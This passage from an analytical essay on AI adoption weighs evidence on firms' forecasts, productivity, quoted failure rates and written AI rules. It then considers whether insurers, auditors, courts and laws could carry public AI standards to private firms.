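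Firms have become better at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares the share of firms expecting to use AI with the share using it six months later. Firms surveyed in the third quarter of 2023 predicted a rise of more than 25 percent, but the actual rise was 14 percent. By late 2025, firms' forecasts were close to the result. However, the reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match later outcomes in their industries.

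Evidence on AI use is better for software development than for most other tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the tools worked for the company's purpose. But the study covers only one company, and a target for the number of changes may encourage developers to split their work into smaller pieces. Bad code can also stay in a product for a long time before anyone notices.

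In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. The tools helped companies write more code, but the evidence that they gave customers more useful software is much weaker. An agency could similarly overestimate AI's value if it counted letters drafted rather than benefit cases correctly decided.

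### What the quoted failure rates measure

The most famous failure rate, that 95 percent of companies get no return from generative AI, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA. The report combined interviews with people at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. Its sample wasn't designed to represent companies in general.

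The 95 percent includes many organisations that never ran a pilot, so it isn't the failure rate of pilots. It concerns tools for specific tasks, such as processing insurance claims. In the report's chart, 60 percent of organisations had investigated such a tool, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had put one into successful use, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. For general chatbots, 40 percent of organisations had succeeded. Project NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommends agents as part of the remedy.

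RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers for a 2024 report on why AI projects fail. The report cites other people's estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail, a figure often credited to RAND as its own finding.

A 2025 survey is more useful because S&P Global Market Intelligence asked roughly 1,000 people in North America and Europe directly about abandoned projects. In that survey, 42 percent of companies had given up most of their AI projects before putting them into service, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Even this doesn't show that they had bought carelessly, since a company that tries 20 inexpensive ideas and drops 15 after testing may be acting more responsibly than one that puts all 20 into service.

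### Whether firms write rules after they adopt

Firms that have had a bad experience with AI may want a standard that others have tested, so an agency that publishes its results late could still find readers. Some of the best evidence that firms write rules after adopting AI comes from Finland, where 27 percent of firms had documented instructions or practices for using AI in 2026, up from 15 percent in 2025. If only firms that use AI write such rules, the share of AI-using firms that have them rose from about 39 to 49 percent.

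But adoption grew even more in absolute terms. At least 28 percent of all Finnish firms were using AI without written rules, compared with at least 23 percent a year earlier. Large firms were much further ahead. Among those with at least 100 employees, 68 percent had documented their practices and 83 percent used AI. The government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* found a similar pattern in Britain, where 56 percent of large businesses had a formal written policy.

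Tilastokeskus doesn't say where the Finnish firms got their rules or whether a bad purchase prompted them. The firms may have borrowed the rules from a ministry, written them to prepare for the EU's AI Act, or generated them with a chatbot. ONS found that about 62 percent of British firms that cited a lack of AI expertise were training or retraining staff, which suggests that firms first try to solve the problem themselves. No study seems to show firms turning to an agency's tested standard after a failed purchase.

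### Insurers, auditors and courts

A public standard could affect a bank that never looks for it. An insurer could charge the bank less for following the standard, an auditor could check the bank against it, and a court could use it to decide whether the bank was careful. This would matter most for firms that adopted AI early, since insurance policies come up for renewal and customers can sue over old systems as well as new ones.

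Insurers have so far responded to AI risks partly by trying to avoid them. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional terms that exclude some harms caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion gives a company reason to worry but no guidance on what to do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, which draws partly on NIST's risk management framework. Public guidance can therefore reach private vendors through insurance, though NIST wrote the framework as voluntary guidance for everyone, not as a purchasing rule for agencies.

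An insurer also cares mainly about losses it might have to pay. Suppose an appeals process would cost a bank $500,000 a year and prevent $100,000 in insured claims. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the bank would be $400,000 worse off. Many customers whom the bank wrongly rejects will never sue, so their losses don't affect the premium.

AI auditors are easier to find than they used to be. In 2024, a British government study counted 524 companies selling AI assurance, which includes audits and testing. But an auditor checks whatever the client hires it to check, which may be a private standard or the client's own policy. Kantara's certificates for identity services, which are based on audits, bring a federal standard to private customers because the standard is specific enough for a service to pass or fail. No comparable certificate exists for the seven minimum practices that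 federal agencies must follow.

Courts have begun to use ordinary law to hold companies responsible for their AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. In California, Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination over its software, which helps employers screen job applicants. In May 2025, more than two years after he sued, a judge let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants too. Neither decision depended on how a government buys or uses AI.

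Public standards could still reach firms through negligence law, which holds people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. American courts may treat a public standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. They may also consider what other companies do, so fast private adoption could make weak safeguards look normal. But common practice doesn't settle whether a company took reasonable care. In a 1932 case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*, an appeals court held the owners liable for lacking working radios that would have picked up storm warnings, although few tugboat companies supplied them.

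Texas gives companies a more direct legal reason to follow public standards. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, gives some protection to companies that find and fix their own violations through internal reviews while following NIST's framework for generative AI or a similar one. No court seems to have used the federal minimum practices or Canada's questionnaire to judge a private firm's use of AI.

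### What would show that a late standard can displace early practice

A good test would compare banks whose AI contracts happened to expire shortly before 19 October 2026 with banks whose contracts expired shortly after. If GSA's clause influences private buyers, the second group should more often get a right to test the live system or run an old model alongside a new one. Researchers would need to exclude terms that vendors had already started offering everybody. They should also check whether the banks used the new rights, because a clause that nobody uses hasn't displaced anything.

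A firm that gave something up to follow the standard would provide stronger evidence than one that only wrote a new policy document, especially if no law required the change and no public contract depended on it. For example, after reading an agency's published results on wrongful rejections, a bank might bring back human reviewers it had replaced with software.

Statistics offices could help by asking firms what they based their written rules on and when they last changed them. The EU's high-risk duties will provide another test from December 2027, because they cover credit scoring but not most fraud detection. If banks start applying the same checks to their fraud models, including ones they bought years earlier, a late public standard will have reached a use the law doesn't cover.
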